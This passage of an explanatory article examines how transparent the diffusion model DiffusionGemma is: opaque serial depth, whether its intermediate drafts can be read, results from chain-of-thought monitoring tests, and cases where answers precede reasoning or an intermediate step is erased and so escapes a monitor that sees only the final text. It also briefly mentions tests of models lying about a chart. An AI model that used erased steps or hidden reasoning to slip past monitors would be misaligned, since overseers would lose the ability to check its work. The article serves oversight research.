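The last row assumes that the model uses all 48 steps. It usually needs 12 to 16, which cuts the depth to about a third, or nine to ten times Gemma 4's. The software that calculated the bounds also counts a sorting operation in mixture-of-experts models that doesn't really add depth. For example, it gives the larger Gemma 4 31B a bound of only 13,750. The ratios are approximate, but the difference between the two assumptions is much too large to come from the sorting.

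### Are the states between steps readable?

The tokens on the canvas are as readable as any other text, but the vectors may also carry information that the model needs. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the probabilities of tokens above a cutoff and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a position has "rain" at 0.60, "snow" at 0.25 and "hail" at 0.10, and thousands of other tokens share the last 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.03, the three words keep their probabilities, but the vector no longer shows which of the other tokens the network preferred.

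They applied this change at every position and every step while the model solved programming, mathematics and science problems. With a cutoff of 0.03, the modified model did as well as the original. Keeping the eight most probable tokens at each position also preserved its performance.

They then checked what these tokens were, using 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 1,024 tokens. A token counted as explained if it, or a token with a similar embedding, appeared in the final text at the same position or within ten positions of it. With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85 per cent of the tokens were explained even in the first steps. Most were guesses about the finished text, sometimes slightly out of place.

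The eight most probable tokens were harder to explain, especially in late steps. By then the network is often almost certain of one token, so the other seven are mostly noise. Engels and colleagues could not rule out that such tokens carry hidden information, so the cutoff is the better basis for calling the vectors readable.

The categories are broad, so a common word such as "the" can easily match something within ten positions by chance. The tokens above the cutoff also keep their exact probabilities, so each step still receives a weighted list of tokens rather than ordinary text. Even if the average score doesn't change, the discarded information could still matter on some problems. Engels and colleagues leave it to future work to find problems where the restriction does harm.

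Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, reject the lower figure on different grounds. They want a rule that developers can apply before training a model. Under their rule, a state counts as readable only if:

- the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand;
- its developers have not added new kinds of output since then;
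- they have not trained the model to use the outputs as a code for some other kind of data.

DiffusionGemma passes a mixture of token embeddings between steps, which fails this test, so it has a high opaque depth regardless of what the vectors contain. LLaDA and Dream have a low opaque depth because they pass only tokens.

Sheffield and colleagues think analyzing DiffusionGemma's vectors is worthwhile but predict that such methods will work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result may not apply to models trained differently, for example with much more reinforcement learning. For DiffusionGemma as released, the experiments support a figure closer to 1.1 than 28.6. The stricter rule is more useful for deciding whether to build a successor, since no one can run those experiments on a model that doesn't exist yet.

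### Monitoring the finished text

Engels and colleagues also compared how well a monitor could detect facts about each model's reasoning from the model's text, using tests that Melody Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced the model's reasoning. In others, every solution depends on one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used one.

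DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were similarly monitorable across the six of 12 test sets that allowed a comparison. In five of the others, at least one model's answers hardly changed when the prompt did. The remaining test set checks whether a model lies about a chart it never received, and DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, so there was nothing to detect.

DiffusionGemma also reasoned more briefly in every test. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so its shorter reasoning probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage. The researchers could not equalize the lengths because developers cannot set a limit on either model's reasoning.

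Part of the difference in length comes from training. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* states that the last training stage cut the length of the model's outputs by nearly half. On seven other benchmarks, with reasoning on, Gemma 4 averaged 7,207 tokens, while DiffusionGemma averaged 5,184 when it wrote from left to right and 4,001 when it wrote by diffusion. Running the monitoring tests on DiffusionGemma in both modes would be a cleaner test of the generation method, because the weights would be the same.

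The result is also less reassuring because the tests provide little evidence about reasoning within a single canvas. An output of 4,001 tokens fills about 16 canvases, which the model finishes from left to right, so a monitor can follow its progress from one canvas to the next. This gap in the evidence could matter more if developers make canvases larger.

### Answers that come before their reasons

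Being able to read a model's intermediate states doesn't necessarily explain how it got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues call the readability of the states variable transparency, and the ability to understand the steps between them algorithmic transparency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already warned that diffusion models might lose algorithmic transparency even with a low opaque depth.

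The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites the work on the vectors as showing that the model keeps its algorithmic transparency, which is a stronger claim than the researchers make. In *how transparent is diffusiongemma and why it matters*, a summary of their study, Engels, McDougall and colleagues still consider the model less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models, and their case studies show why.

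In one, they asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first denoising step, the network had hardly settled on any words, but it gave padding a probability of almost 1 at every position beyond 55. The finished answer had 50 tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability that position $i$ contains padding, the expected length is

$$\sum_i(1-p_i).$$

For a canvas of four positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, the estimated length is 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.3 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate was close to the final length after one step and almost exact after three.

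In another case, they asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told the model to give its answer before its reasoning. At step 3, the network's predictions were split about equally between a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and a one-digit answer. Because an extra digit moves all the later words by one position, the canvas contained two overlapping versions of the same sentence. Engels and colleagues call this "sequence smearing". At step 4, the network favoured 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8. (The squares run from 21² to 28². Including 400 itself would make nine.)

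The answer comes first in the finished text, as the prompt required. If a GPT-style model had written it, the explanation could not have influenced the answer. In DiffusionGemma it probably did, but the only evidence is that the answer changed after the reasoning appeared. Preventing the answer's position from attending to the reasoning would test this directly. The model also sometimes settles on a wrong answer early and keeps it, especially when a correction would shift the rest of the text.

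In the third case, a step disappears from the final text. The researchers asked the model to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, but to replace the last digit with "Gold" whenever a number ended in 3. In the Fibonacci sequence, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, but calculating 21 still requires the 13. In a successful run, DiffusionGemma first wrote the digit 3, worked out the later terms, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold".

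A monitor given only the final text would miss the 3. That step is easy to guess here, but a model could in principle use and erase less obvious ones. Giving the monitor the intermediate predictions would help, but it would then have much more to check. An output of 4,000 tokens with 12 steps per canvas involves about 48,000 sets of predictions, many with more than one plausible token.

### How common is this behaviour?

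Engels and colleagues chose these cases because they were interesting, and leave open how often such behaviour occurs. In many programming tasks, they saw that the model tended to write the main logic of a function first and go back later to fill in the comments and variables above it. Words that the model was sure to need, such as "bracket" in a function about brackets, at first had some probability at many neighbouring positions. This spread did not occur when the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on the one before.

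Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured the order more systematically by recording when the sampler accepted each token for 686 prompts of six kinds. They found a partial tendency to work from left to right, with a good deal of disorder. The sampler accepted about 13 to 26 tokens at a time. For some kinds of prompt, as many as 72 per cent of all pairs of tokens entered the text in the same step, so even a complete log of the denoising steps leaves much of the order within a canvas undetermined.

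### Looking inside the network between steps

To find out how one draft leads to the next, researchers need to examine the layers in between. Engels and colleagues struggled to get the logit lens, an obvious tool for this, to work well on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers, and don't know why. The lens does work on the self-conditioning vectors, because they come from the network's final predictions.

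Bidirectional attention and denoising can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have used versions of the logit lens on LLaDA and Dream. Engels and colleagues suggest trying the tuned lens and "patchscopes", which insert an internal vector into a separate prompt and have the model describe its content. DiffusionGemma might suit patchscopes because it already takes vectors as input.

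Activation patching could work across steps as well as layers. In the square-number example, a researcher could run the model on a question with different limits, then copy the self-conditioning vectors for the reasoning from that run into the original run at step 5. If the answer then changed to fit the other limits, the information about those limits must have passed through the copied vectors. Engels and colleagues propose patching of this general kind as an open problem, along with finding out whether some components work mainly in early steps and others in late ones.

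### Hidden states in recurrent models

The state of a recurrent model such as Mamba is also unreadable, but it passes from token to token within a layer instead of from draft to draft. An opaque path can therefore move up through the layers and along the text, but never back down to an earlier layer. For recurrent networks in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound proportional to

$$(L+T)\log D.$$

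With 50 layers, 10,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, the count is about 120,600 for a recurrent model and about 1,260 for a transformer, ignoring constant factors. By this count, a recurrent model could do far more unreadable reasoning than a transformer.

Sheffield and colleagues reach a much lower estimate for Mamba because its updates are linear. In the earlier one-number example, the first two updates are "halve the state and add 4" and "halve the state and add 2". Together they equal "divide the state by 4 and add 4". A program can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Each layer then needs about 14 rounds for 10,000 tokens instead of 10,000 updates in sequence. Since opaque depth refers to the shallowest circuit, Mamba's is only moderately greater than a transformer's, even if the program runs it one token at a time.

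The two papers are compatible because the first bound also covers recurrent networks whose updates can't be combined in this way. The delta rule allows a similar shortcut but adds more depth than Mamba. Sheffield and colleagues report that Kimi-K3, which uses delta-rule layers, is significantly deeper per layer than standard transformers, which they find somewhat concerning.

Mamba never revises a token, so the order of its text is simpler to interpret than the order of DiffusionGemma's, although Mamba's state may be harder to read than DiffusionGemma's intermediate drafts. If a Mamba model answered "9" and then listed eight squares, the 9 would stay in the text. If it answered "8" before listing the squares, the list could not have produced the answer.
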